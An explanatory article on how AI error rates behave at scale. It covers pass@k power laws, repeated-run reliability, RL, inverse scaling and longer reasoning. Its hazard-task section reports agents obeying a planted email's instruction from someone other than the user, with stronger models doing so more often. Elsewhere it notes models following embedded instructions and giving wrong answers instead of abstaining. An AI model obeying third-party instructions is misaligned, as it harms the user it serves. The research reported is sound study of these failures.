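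Wrong answer keys probably don't explain all of the remaining error, since the failures depend on the skill a question requires. Accuracy stayed below 20 percent in 42 percent of the records for reasoning questions, against 27 percent for perception questions. When Zhao and colleagues fitted a scaling curve to each combination of skill and scene, the error floor for reading text was close to zero in every kind of scene, but for reasoning about aerial and satellite pictures it was 78 percent. Random mistakes in the answer keys would not produce such differences. But question writers may make more mistakes on harder questions, so the pattern doesn't rule out wrong keys as the full explanation.

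Even if every answer key is right, the study is limited evidence about the last few percent of errors. The models tested score far below the maximum on these benchmarks, so many of the stuck questions may require ordinary abilities that the models lack. They are also well behind the leading models, and they had to reply with a single letter without working through the problem first. A model that can reason, or enlarge part of a picture, might answer some of the same questions easily.

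### How a curve can flatten without a floor

If some errors fall much faster with scale than others, the total error rate can flatten even though every part of it keeps falling toward zero. Suppose a model gets 10 percent of questions wrong, and nine of those ten percentage points fall as C^−0.5 while the other falls as C^−0.1, where C is the amount of computation relative to today's.

| Computation (C) | Fast part | Slow part | Total error | Slow part's share of the total |
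|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.90% | 0.63% | 1.53% | 41% |
| 10,000 | 0.09% | 0.40% | 0.49% | 82% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.009% | 0.25% | 0.26% | 97% |

Going from 1 to 100 units of computation divides the error by 6.5, but going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 divides it by only 1.9. The usual formula with a floor, fitted to the first three rows, passes through all three points exactly and gives a floor of 0.34 percent. The error in the fourth row is lower than that.

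In this example, the last errors differ from most of the early ones because nearly all of them belong to the slow part. They were there from the start but were easy to overlook because they made up only a tenth of the total. Scaling keeps reducing them indefinitely, but eventually each further tenfold reduction takes about ten billion times as much computation.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proves a general version of this result. When both axes are logarithmic, a single power law is a straight line whose slope is its exponent. For a sum of power laws, the slope at any point is the average of the exponents, weighted by how much each part contributes to the total there:

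slope = w₁α₁ + w₂α₂ + …

As the resource grows, the slope changes at a rate equal to the variance of the exponents under the same weights. A variance is never negative, so the slope can only rise towards the largest exponent. Canale applies this to the effort needed to keep larger models safe, which may grow with size, but the proof also works for quantities that fall. Their exponents are negative, and the largest is the one closest to zero, so the curve flattens towards the slope of its slowest-falling part. In the example above, the slope goes from −0.46 in the first row to −0.11 in the last.

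A straight line fitted to small models will therefore predict too little error for large ones. A line through the first two rows of the table predicts an error of about 0.04 percent at a million units of computation, but the true figure is 0.26 percent. Leaving out the floor makes the forecast too optimistic in this example, while adding one makes it too pessimistic, even though each forecast would have fitted its own data perfectly.

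The curves that Zhao and colleagues fitted show the same difficulty in real data. They fitted the usual formula, with separate terms for model size and visual tokens, to each model series on different types of question. Of the 40 resulting floors, 26 were 1 percent or less and only ten were 20 percent or more. These low floors may still be consistent with their finding that about a third of the records stay wrong, because some of the curves approach their floors extremely slowly. For InternVL2.5 on one set of perception questions, the floor is only 0.1 percent, but the exponent for model size is 0.068, so halving the part of the error that depends on size would take about 27,000 times as many parameters.

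The floors are also very uncertain. For each of the 20 combinations of series and benchmark, Zhao and colleagues repeated their fit on 500 random resamples of the pictures. For the InternVL3 series on TreeBench, a test of visual reasoning, the plausible floors ran from 0.1 to 52 percent, so the data are about as consistent with future models getting nearly every question right as with them still getting half wrong. The range excluded a floor near zero in only one of the 20 combinations. That range ran from 44 to 48 percent, but the estimate dropped to 38 percent when the researchers allowed a narrower range of exponents.

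Fits to task scores may also fail in other ways. Lourie and colleagues include abilities that appear suddenly and tasks on which larger models do worse among the known obstacles to predicting task performance from smaller models. A sum of falling power laws cannot describe a task where error rises, and it would not predict a sudden drop in error. A forecast for the last few percent therefore depends on numbers that the data barely determine and on a formula that may not hold for the task at all.

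Measuring the stuck questions separately is more informative than fitting a curve to the total. Accuracy on these questions rose with scaling in all five series, in the settings that Zhao and colleagues had not used to identify them. It rose by 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points for each doubling of the product of model size and visual tokens, compared with 3.1 to 4.6 points for the responsive questions. Such small gains could be the start of a very slow curve or noise around an error floor. At 0.6 points per doubling, going from 8 to 50 percent correct would take 70 doublings, so whether the curve is very slow or flat would hardly matter to anyone using these models.

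## What repeated attempts show about the remaining failures

Zhao and colleagues required the models they tested to answer with a single letter. A wrong letter could mean that a model lacked the ability or that it had the ability but made a mistake. Running a model on the same question many times helps distinguish these cases, because a model that sometimes succeeds usually has some way of reaching the answer.

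### Why the gains from retrying follow a power law

For *Large Language Monkeys*, a paper from 2024, Brown and colleagues let language models try maths and coding problems over and over, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. This is pass@k, and its average over all the problems closely followed the formula

−log(pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b),

where a and b depend on the model and the benchmark. When pass@k is close to 1, the left side is almost exactly the share of problems still unsolved. That share therefore falls as a power law in the number of attempts.

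Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why this is puzzling. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. This falls exponentially as k grows, much faster than any power law. They checked Brown and colleagues' results for the Pythia models on 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, and found that failure fell exponentially on every problem and only the average across problems followed a power law.

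This happens because success rates differ from problem to problem. The table compares two imaginary models that both solve half of all problems on the first attempt. One has a 50 percent chance of success on each problem. The other has success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, so the average chance that all k attempts at a problem fail is exactly 1/(k + 1).

| Attempts | Unsolved, if every problem has a 50% success rate | Unsolved, if success rates are spread evenly |
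|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 99 | practically none | 1% |
| 999 | practically none | 0.1% |

If the model's success rates on different problems are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, going from 90 to 99 percent of problems solved takes about ten times as many attempts, and so does going from 99 to 99.9 percent. The model solves the easy problems early, and the ones left are those it hardly ever solves. Problems still unsolved after 99 attempts have an average success rate of about 1 percent per attempt.

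Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average failure rate follows a power law with exponent b only if the density of problems with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) near p = 0. An even spread of success rates gives b = 1. If problems crowd together near zero so that b is 0.5, cutting the failure rate tenfold takes 100 times as many attempts. If every problem has at least some minimum success rate, such as 5 percent, the average failure rate eventually falls exponentially too.

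Hutter's learning curve has nearly the same mathematics as the curve for repeated attempts, with training examples in place of attempts and the frequency of a case in place of the success rate. Both curves look smooth but average over very different items, and the rarest or hardest items determine the last part of each curve.

However, the Pythia models are weak. Most of the distributions Schaeffer and colleagues fitted reached a maximum success rate of only about 1 or 10 percent. The power law in their data therefore describes how weak models first succeed, and it may not apply to the few errors that strong models still make.

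Counting successes also can't distinguish a missing ability from one that very rarely succeeds. A problem with a success rate of one in a million will look impossible after 10,000 attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues deal with this by fitting a curve to the success rates they can measure and extending it towards zero. With artificial data, this predicted the exponent b about as well as the usual method did with 100 to 10,000 times as many attempts. But a smooth curve can't represent a group of problems with a success rate of exactly zero. If 2 percent of problems were like this, the failure rate would follow a power law for a while and then level off at 2 percent.

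A high pass@k can also come from luck. Someone who guesses at random on a four-option question has a 99.7 percent chance of being right at least once in 20 tries. Pass@k is better evidence of ability on tasks where a lucky guess is unlikely, such as writing a working program. Even on these tasks, a user benefits from a correct attempt only if they can recognise it.

### How training changes the hardest questions

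A model's success rates change as it learns, and Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, calculates how this affects retrying in a system simple enough to solve with algebra. A fixed network turns each input into a list of numbers, and training adjusts only how the last layer combines them into a prediction. The right answer to each input varies randomly around a mean, much more for some inputs than for others. Each attempt draws a new right answer and succeeds if the prediction is close enough to it.

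An input can have a success rate near zero because its answer varies widely or because training has left the prediction far from the mean. Levi shows that after many attempts the failure rate falls as k^(−βₑ), where

βₑ = the smaller of β and γ(N).

β depends on how many inputs have widely varying answers, which no amount of training can change. γ(N) is inversely proportional to the model's average squared error after training on N examples. Once there is plenty of data, that error falls as 1/N, so doubling the data doubles γ.

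Suppose β is 2 and γ is 0.5. Cutting the failure rate tenfold then takes 100 times as many attempts. Doubling the training data raises γ to 1 and reduces this to 10 times as many. Doubling it again raises γ to 2 and reduces this to about three times as many. More training after that still lowers the failure rate, but it no longer makes each retry more effective. Levi therefore advises developers to spend on training until the exponent is near its limit, then on extra attempts.

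Simulations agreed with the algebra. Levi found similar behaviour in photographs whose labels people disagreed on and in an experiment in which one model learned grade-school maths from another. If large models behave the same way, training removes the part of the hard tail that comes from the model's own shortcomings, and retries then work better on what is left.

The system's setup limits what it can show about missing abilities. Its answers follow a normal distribution, which gives every value some probability, so every input has a success rate above zero. Also, the right answer changes between attempts while the prediction stays fixed, which is the reverse of what happens with a language model. Levi argues that this difference affects only the constants in the formula, not the exponent.

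### Easy questions that need sixteen right answers

Retrying shows what a model can do at its best, but Kelly and colleagues built Humanity's First Exam, the test with the coffee mugs, to find out what models get right every time. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each of the test's 136 question families has a seed question and three variants, which change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on four attempts each, for a total of 16 right answers. This score is called family pass^4.

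Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five got 96 to 98 percent of single attempts right but passed only 85.8 percent of families on average (range 80.5 to 92.4 percent). The weakest of the 18 passed 18.6 percent.

Some drop is inevitable when 16 answers must all be right. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right on 97.8 percent of single attempts. If its errors were independent, it would pass 0.978¹⁶ of the families, or about 70 percent. If its errors were fully concentrated, with each family either entirely right or entirely wrong, it would pass 97.8 percent. It passed 92.4 percent, so its errors are much closer to the concentrated pattern than to the independent one.

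A full round has 16 answers for each of the 136 families, so an error rate of 2.2 percent means about 48 wrong answers. GPT-6.2 Astra failed about ten families, so each failed family had between four and five wrong answers on average. If the errors had been independent, it would have failed about 41 families, with little more than one wrong answer in each.

These totals would result if the model failed one variant in each bad family on all four attempts. They would also result if it failed each of the four variants about a quarter of the time. The totals therefore don't show whether the errors are persistent, as in the first case, or intermittent, as in the second.

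The best five models also scored 100 percent on family pass@4, which Faisal describes as solving a family at least once. If one right answer in 16 is enough, a model could get full marks without ever solving three of the four variants. A perfect score would then be weak evidence that a model has all the abilities tested.

Kelly and colleagues also kept a seed question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts. A question that each model gets wrong 1 percent of the time had an 18 percent chance of passing this filter, compared with 88 percent for a question that each gets wrong 10 percent of the time. The exam therefore contains relatively few of the rarest failures, and its error rates are probably higher than those for easy questions in general. The reviewers also required that a failure would look absurd to people, which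 favours some kinds of mistake over others.

Faisal reports that human raters answered 90.8 percent of the questions correctly on a single attempt, which is lower than the best models' scores. Kelly and colleagues had already dropped any seed question that fewer than three of four raters got right. People might also score quite low if the standard were 16 right answers in a row.

### Where the wrong answers are

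Errors in visual perception account for 73 percent of the wrong answers. In Rojas's breakdown, misjudged positions, directions or paths make up 31 percent of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23 percent. Some concentration of visual errors is expected because 58 percent of the questions include a picture, but visual errors per picture question were still about twice as common as other errors per text question.

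More than half of the mistakes on this exam involve misjudging positions or miscounting objects, which is evidence against the remaining errors being widely scattered, at least here. Improving those two abilities could therefore remove many errors at once. But "miscounting" covers different problems. One model may count the same mug twice, while another misses a mug behind a plate, and a developer might need different training data for each. The exam's selection rules may also have favoured visual failures.

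Kelly and colleagues found that extra test-time reasoning, the work a model does on a question before answering, helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols. This makes sense if the model makes its mistake when it takes in the picture. If it never registers that two mugs are separate objects, any further reasoning starts from the wrong number of mugs.

Small errors in perception can also compound within a single question, as they do over the steps of a long task. One picture shows a neon sign with five words, and the model has to give the colour of the third letter in each. If its mistakes are independent, a model that reads each colour correctly 99 percent of the time will get all five right only about 95 percent of the time.

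### The same business tasks twenty times over

More can change between attempts when an agent does a task than when a model takes an exam. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 simulated office tasks in the Thinkingbox-Bench test. The tasks include refunding part of an order, changing a hotel booking and giving an employee access to an application. Another AI model plays the customer or employee and reveals some facts only if the agent asks. An attempt succeeds only if the company's databases end up in the right state with no unwanted changes. For some tasks, the agent's final message must also meet certain requirements.

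Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, succeeded on 51.7 percent of single attempts. It solved 89.4 percent of tasks at least once and 10.9 percent every time, so it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on 78 percent of tasks. Most of its failures were therefore on tasks it had solved at least once. Claude Opus 5 had the highest single-attempt success rate, at 66.5 percent, and solved 47.5 percent of tasks on all 20 attempts. If it had been equally likely to fail on every task, it would have solved only about 0.03 percent of them on all 20 attempts.

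The standard errors that Li and colleagues report reveal more about the other models. For a given average, a larger standard error means that success rates differ more from task to task, because some tasks nearly always succeed and others nearly always fail. If a is the pass@1 and SE its standard error, both as fractions, the run-to-run variation as a share of the most that the model's accuracy allows is approximately

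(1 − 507 × SE²/(a(1 − a)))/0.95.

The 0.95 corrects for the noise in success rates measured from only 20 attempts. As with the Princeton data, a low share means a model mostly fails the same tasks each time.

| Model | pass@1 | Standard error (percentage points) | Variation as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 1.91 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 1.63 | 43% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 2.03 | 15% |
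| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 1.55 | 53% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 1.56 | 53% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, an open model, are almost equal on single attempts, but their failures are very different. GPT-6 Astra is closer to the imaginary Model A in the first section, while Kimi-K3 is closer to Model B and succeeded on all 20 attempts for only 17.6 percent of tasks. A company that could check the results would therefore gain much more from retries with Kimi-K3 than with GPT-6 Astra.

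The comparison also shows that models with similar accuracy can differ in how steady they are. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same pass@1, but GPT-5.4 has more than twice the run-to-run variation.

Some of this variation comes from the simulated customer. The opening request is the same each time, but the customer may phrase later replies differently. An agent that handles one phrasing and not another would look inconsistent here even if it always did the same thing in the same conversation. But all the models face the same simulated customer, so changes in phrasing can't easily explain the large differences between them.

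Twenty attempts are too few to settle what a model can do on any one task. By the 5 percent standard used earlier, a model that fails a task all 20 times could have a true success rate of up to 14 percent on it, and a model that solves it all 20 times could have a failure rate just as high. So Qwen3.8-27B is probably able to solve some of the 54 or so tasks it never solved, and would probably fail a later attempt at some of the 55 or so it always solved.

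Li and colleagues also classified the failed attempts. On average, about 80 percent of a model's failures involved tools, and the share was 96 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 97 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The agent might not recover from an error message or a failed search, and might then carry on as if the step had worked. Like the visual errors in Humanity's First Exam, these failures have much in common. But the category ranges from a misspelt name to a refund that a company's policy forbids, so grouping the failures together doesn't show that one repair would fix them all.

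### Persistent errors on tasks a model can do

An error that recurs on every retry doesn't necessarily come from a missing ability. Lia and Roy Dipta gave agents tasks with and without planted hazards. In one task, a user asks the agent to change a payment password to one the user has chosen. The hazard is an email in which one of the user's contacts suggests a different password. The agent should ignore the email, and the steps for changing the password are the same with or without it.

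Thirteen models attempted every task four times. With all the hazards present, 12 of them solved fewer tasks in four attempts than in a single attempt without hazards. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 93 percent of the time without hazards, but with them it solved only 44 percent of tasks in at least one of four attempts. So on about half of the tasks, it failed all four attempts at something it could normally do.

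The most damaging hazard was an instruction from someone other than the user, which made agents lose 42 percent of tasks on average. The strongest models lost more tasks to it than the weakest. An agent that regularly obeys the wrong person will do so again on the next attempt, so a majority vote among its attempts would repeat the mistake. Such an agent can change a password but lacks the judgement to know whose instructions count. Whether that is a missing ability depends on how broadly the task is defined.

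When a model fails repeatedly in the same situation, something about how it responds is stable. That can be a gap in the model's knowledge, a bad habit, or a misreading of what the user wants, which makes it harder to sort errors by counting retries.

### Changing the words instead of trying again

A model that always picks its most probable next word should give the same answer each time it gets the same question, so repeating the question doesn't show how reliable its knowledge is. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead set 13 models to pick words this way and gave them both the original question and several rewordings meant to preserve its meaning. The questions came from two sets of factual questions and two sets of maths problems.

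Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 percentage points across different wordings, but the answers to individual questions changed much more often. Qwen-3 1.7B, a small open model, got 16.9 percent of the questions in TruthfulQA right with the original wording. Its accuracy was the same when Faghih and colleagues took its most common result for each question across the different wordings, but that result differed from the original one on 23 percent of questions. They graded answers to factual questions as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so some of these changes were between a wrong answer and no answer.

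Stronger models were more consistent, but their results still varied with the wording. GPT-4.1 solved 94.0 percent of the GSM8K maths problems in their original wording. Its results differed between wordings on 15 percent of the problems, so it solved at most 85 percent in every wording. An error that appears every time someone repeats the exact question can therefore appear only some of the time when users word it differently. Whether the model "has" the ability depends partly on which rewordings count as the same question.

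Rewording a question can also accidentally change its meaning. Faghih and colleagues had people check about 1,250 pairs, and the checkers agreed that 92 to 98 percent had the same meaning, depending on the dataset. If each question had five rewordings and 3 percent of rewordings were faulty, about 14 percent of the questions would have at least one faulty version, which is close to the share of questions on which GPT-4.1 had mixed results. The researchers say that stricter checks did not change their conclusions. Still, GPT-4.1's most common answer across wordings was right 93.6 percent of the time, almost the same as with the original wording, and a few faulty rewordings would produce the same pattern.

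Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen 3 and found that larger models were generally more accurate and more consistent. On GSM8K, the share of problems with mixed results fell from 48 percent for the smallest model to 16 percent for the largest. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, that share rose from 8 to 47 percent as the models grew, then fell to 35 percent. The smallest model was consistent there because it knew almost none of the answers. The Princeton group's consistency scores showed the same pattern, in which partly learning something makes a model look less consistent.

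Faghih and colleagues also tried to recover knowledge that models could reach only when a question was worded in certain ways. They had each model reword the question several times before answering. On a sample of SimpleQA, six of seven models gave more correct answers, but much of the gain came from answering questions they had previously declined. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2 to 12.3 percent, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5 to 68.2 percent. GPT-4.1 did better, with correct answers rising from 39.4 to 41.8 percent and wrong answers hardly changing. The newest models in the study were already well behind the leading ones when the study appeared, so its error rates are weak evidence about current systems.

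### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or steadies them

If most remaining failures happen because models use the abilities they have inconsistently, developers need training that makes them more reliable. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, may do that. Researchers disagree about whether it also teaches new abilities.

In 2025, Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, coding and visual reasoning. The models did better on single attempts after this training, but with enough attempts the original models caught up and often overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mainly makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already find. Later that year, researchers at Nvidia disputed this in the paper *ProRL*. They trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and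 reported that it solved some problems that the original model could not solve in any number of attempts.

The curves can cross if, for example, training raises a model's chance of answering correctly from 60 to 98 percent on half of the questions but lowers it from 2 percent to zero on the other half.

| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31% | 99.7% |
| After training | 49% | 50% |

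For most users the trained model is clearly better, but it has lost the rare successes that made the original so good with 256 attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues' theorem shows that the success rates closest to zero determine how the curve ends, so a comparison at large k depends on the questions a model rarely gets right. This makes such comparisons fragile. On questions with short answers, some of the rare successes could be lucky guesses, and a model that stops guessing hasn't lost an ability.

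In a newer example, Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.8-27B in their simulated offices. This raised its pass@1 from 51.7 to 60.8 percent, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3. By the calculation from standard errors, its run-to-run variation fell from 53 to 42 percent of the maximum, so the training made the model steadier than the gain in accuracy alone would have made it.

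The model didn't need new abilities to make this gain. It had already solved 89.4 percent of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, so it had plenty of room to improve by solving those tasks more often. This fits Yue and colleagues' view but doesn't refute *ProRL*, because the gain could also include some tasks that were previously out of reach. Even if the model solved a task it had failed 20 times, that would be weak evidence of a new ability, because a model that solves a task 10 percent of the time has about a 12 percent chance of failing it 20 times in a row.

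The way this training works gives a reason to expect steadier performance. Li and colleagues used a method called GRPO, in which a model makes several attempts at the same task and training strengthens whatever led to better results than the average attempt. If the attempts all fail or all succeed, none is better than the others, and the model learns nothing from that task. It therefore learns directly only from tasks with mixed results, where its errors are intermittent. Training can still make other tasks possible, because a skill strengthened on one task may be useful on another.

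This also means that a model trained with this method has less to learn from as it approaches perfection. Suppose the model makes a group of 16 attempts at each task. If it succeeds 90 percent of the time on every task, about 81 percent of the groups contain at least one failure. At 99 percent this falls to 15 percent, and at 99.9 percent to 1.6 percent. From there, each further tenfold drop in the failure rate makes useful groups about ten times as rare. Developers can leave out tasks that a model already handles well, but they first have to run enough attempts to identify them.

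## Errors that grow as models get larger or think longer

Reinforcement learning can make a model more consistent on tasks it already solves some of the time. But some errors become more common as models get larger or reason longer, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling. This matters for the last few percent of errors because the average error rate can keep falling while one kind of error grows.

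Suppose that scaling up a model cuts its total error rate from 10 to 2 percent, but the rate of one kind of error rises from 0.1 to 0.3 percent. That kind's share of all errors then rises from 1 to 15 percent. The table continues both trends for two more steps. In each step, the rate of the growing kind triples, and the rate of all other errors falls by the same factor as in the first step.

| Step | Other errors | Growing kind | Total error rate | Growing kind's share |
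|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9% | 0.1% | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 0.3% | 2% | 15% |
| 3 | 0.29% | 0.9% | 1.19% | 76% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 2.7% | 2.75% | 98% |

The total number of errors falls up to the third step, even though the growing kind already makes up three quarters of them by then. But a rising share doesn't prove that a kind of error is growing, because the share also rises when that kind shrinks more slowly than the rest, as in the earlier example of errors that fall at different speeds.

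*DecoyCount* (2026) tests how well models count things in pictures that contain visual decoys, with and without a cue about how to count them. Without the cue, the error rate fell from 85.9 percent for the 4-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3.5 to 80.6 percent for the 27-billion-parameter version. The cue removed 8.8 points of error for the small model and 13.4 for the large one, so the share of errors it could fix grew from about 10 to 17 percent. The larger model had apparently learned ways of counting that it often didn't use without the cue. But both models fail most of the questions, so these errors are far from the last few percent.

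### The Inverse Scaling Prize

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. The organisers tested 99 entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. The largest model was trained with about 100,000 times as much computation as the smallest. Eleven tasks won the lowest prize, and none met the standard for a higher one. Human checkers agreed with at least 98 percent of the official answers on every winning task, so label errors can't explain the results.

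The organisers suspected four causes.

| Suspected cause | Example | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text overrides the instruction | Finish "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy" | "fonder" |
| The model imitates faulty reasoning in human writing | If John has a pet, he has a dog. He has no dog. Does it follow that he has no pet? | "No" |
| The model does an easier task that looks similar | A beagle is not a type of what, dog or pigeon? | "dog" |
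| The prompt contains correct but misleading examples | Was this bet worth taking? (In all the examples, good bets paid off.) | Judging the bet by how it turned out |

The beagle question comes from a task called NeQA, whose makers inserted the word "not" into ordinary multiple-choice questions, which swaps the right and wrong answers. Small models scored about 50 percent, as they would by guessing, but many larger ones scored below that. A little algebra shows how this can happen. Let k be the chance that a model knows the underlying fact, and n the chance that it takes the "not" into account. If it knows the fact but misses the "not", it always picks the wrong answer. If it doesn't know the fact, it guesses. Its accuracy is then

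kn + (1 − k)/2 = 1/2 + k(n − 1/2).

When n, the chance that a model applies the "not", is below one half, learning more facts lowers the score. A small model that has learned one fact in ten and never applies the "not" scores 45 percent. A larger model that has learned nine facts in ten and applies the "not" one time in ten scores only 14 percent, although it is better at both parts of the task. If both rates rise to 95 percent, the score rises to 93 percent.

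McKenzie and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the training objective. A model that learns to predict text gets better at reproducing famous quotations and common fallacies, whether or not the user wants them. Further training to follow instructions didn't always help. When models had to repeat sentences that contained small mistakes, performance fell more steeply with size in models that had this training. In another task, models had to copy text that included an instruction they should have ignored. They improved with size at first and then got worse, perhaps because they had become better at following instructions of any sort. The agents that Lia and Roy Dipta tested in 2026 had a similar weakness. The strongest agents failed the most tasks because of instructions from someone other than the user.

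### What happened at larger sizes

Several of these trends soon reversed. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested the eleven tasks on Google's PaLM, whose largest version had used about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance kept falling on four tasks, fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one. Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models learn the easier, misleading task and larger ones learn to ignore it, much as n eventually passes one half in the formula above.

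They also warned that the tasks were not solved. On several of them, the largest PaLM model did no better than the smallest, and on negated questions even the best model scored close to chance. OpenAI's GPT-4 later got nearly all the logic problems about pets and dogs right, but it scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model on the task with altered quotations.

There is less evidence about how newer models do on the contest's tasks. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, gave some of them to reasoning models and found that accuracy hardly fell as the models reasoned longer, but this doesn't show how accuracy changes with model size. Negation may still cause trouble. On the questions about negation and exceptions in *BrainBench* (2026), a set of short trick questions, GPT-5.4 scored 47 percent with reasoning turned on, while the much older and smaller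 GPT-4o mini scored 73 percent. The scores are all close to multiples of one fifteenth, so the models probably got 7 and 11 questions right out of 15, a difference that could easily be luck. In most of the other categories, GPT-4o mini was among the worst models.

The contest was a search for tasks that would make large models fail, so it couldn't show how common inverse scaling is. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, looked for it in eight standard benchmarks of questions about pictures. They compared larger and smaller models from the same series, 19 open models in all, on each category of question. The smaller model got at least five more questions right in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6 percent. When they compared only the smallest and largest models in the three series with more than two sizes, this happened in 9 of 666 comparisons, or 1.4 percent.

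Some of the differences Saxena and colleagues found are too big to be luck. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved 84 percent of a set of picture jigsaws, while one with 32 billion solved 62 percent. But in 87 percent of the affected categories, accuracy went up and down as size increased instead of falling steadily. The models in a series may also differ in their training data or in the part that processes pictures. The results are therefore good evidence that a particular larger model can be worse at something, but much weaker evidence that size itself is the cause.

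*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) graded how harmful 21 open models' mistakes were and reported that a larger fraction of the bigger models' mistakes were severe. This relationship reverses when the analysis counts mistakes at or above a fixed severity level instead of choosing a threshold for each model, so the result is poor evidence that scaling makes the worst errors more common.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

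Gema and colleagues built tasks to find out when test-time reasoning makes models less accurate. Some questions were trivial but included distracting information. A prompt might mention an apple and an orange, add irrelevant statements about probability, and end with the question of how many fruits there are. The correct answer to these questions was always two. The researchers tested nine models in two ways. In one, they asked for different amounts of reasoning. In the other, they left the amount unspecified, had each model answer every question five times, and compared its shorter answers with its longer ones.

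Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect when it did little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent as its reasoning got longer. With five distractions in the prompt, DeepSeek R1 was right on about 70 percent of its shortest answers and 30 percent of its longest. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 changed little.

The result for DeepSeek R1 doesn't show that longer reasoning caused its mistakes. Confusion may make a model write more, in which case its longest answers would be its worst even if the length did no harm. When the researchers set the amount of reasoning, DeepSeek R1's accuracy stayed about the same. Claude Opus 4 became less accurate with more reasoning whether it or the researchers set the amount, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning caused the mistakes.

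Recognising a familiar problem could also mislead the models. In one question, they read about a room in which two people probably share a birthday, as in a well-known puzzle, and then had to say how many rooms there were. They often started on the puzzle's usual calculation instead of answering "one". o3 did better when the researchers added more distractions, apparently because the puzzle became harder to recognise. This resembles the altered quotations in the earlier contest, except that the model recalls a method instead of a phrase.

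In another task, models had to predict students' grades from their habits. When Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, it relied less on hours of study, which predicted grades best, and more on sleep and stress. Giving the model a few examples of students with their grades largely corrected this. Gema and colleagues found that accuracy on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks stayed high however long the models reasoned.

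Later work supports part of this. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) sorted answers by length in the same way and found that when the prompt included misleading material, longer reasoning went with lower accuracy on every benchmark. Without that material, longer reasoning went with lower accuracy on two benchmarks and higher accuracy on two. As with the DeepSeek R1 result, this doesn't establish that longer reasoning caused the errors. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (Bae, Ok and colleagues, 2025) found that distracting objects in pictures lowered accuracy without making the reasoning longer, so distraction can do harm by itself.

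Extra reasoning can also fail to help. On factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as much reasoning at its higher settings with almost no change in accuracy, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025). GPT-5 mini gave more false answers as it reasoned longer. Reasoning can't give a model a fact it never learned, and can lead it to a plausible but false answer instead.

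Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether such errors are the same every time. They ran models at least 30 times on most questions and split the error into bias, which is consistent across attempts, and variance, which differs between them. A model's longer and shorter attempts at the same questions were similarly accurate, but the errors in the longer attempts were much less consistent. This makes them closer to intermittent errors than persistent ones, and combining several attempts reduced the share of error due to variance.

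They also found that as Qwen3 models got larger, total error fell on both easy and hard questions. The inconsistent share of that error shrank on easy questions but stayed the same or grew on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. Because total error fell, inconsistent errors could still have become rarer even where their share grew.

### Wrong answers in place of no answer

A model can also make more mistakes because it tries to answer more questions. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues divided answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant answers include refusals and text that doesn't address the question. A hypothetical early model might get 30 percent of questions right, avoid 50 percent and get 20 percent wrong. If its successor gets 60 percent right, avoids 5 percent and gets 35 percent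 wrong, its accuracy has doubled, but it also gives users 75 percent more wrong answers.

Zhou and colleagues tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM series on addition, anagrams, geography, science and text editing. Among models without extra training to follow instructions, larger ones gave considerably more incorrect answers. Models with that training avoided far fewer questions, and GPT-4 hardly avoided any. Models also didn't avoid hard questions much more often than easy ones. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones, so human review didn't make up for this.

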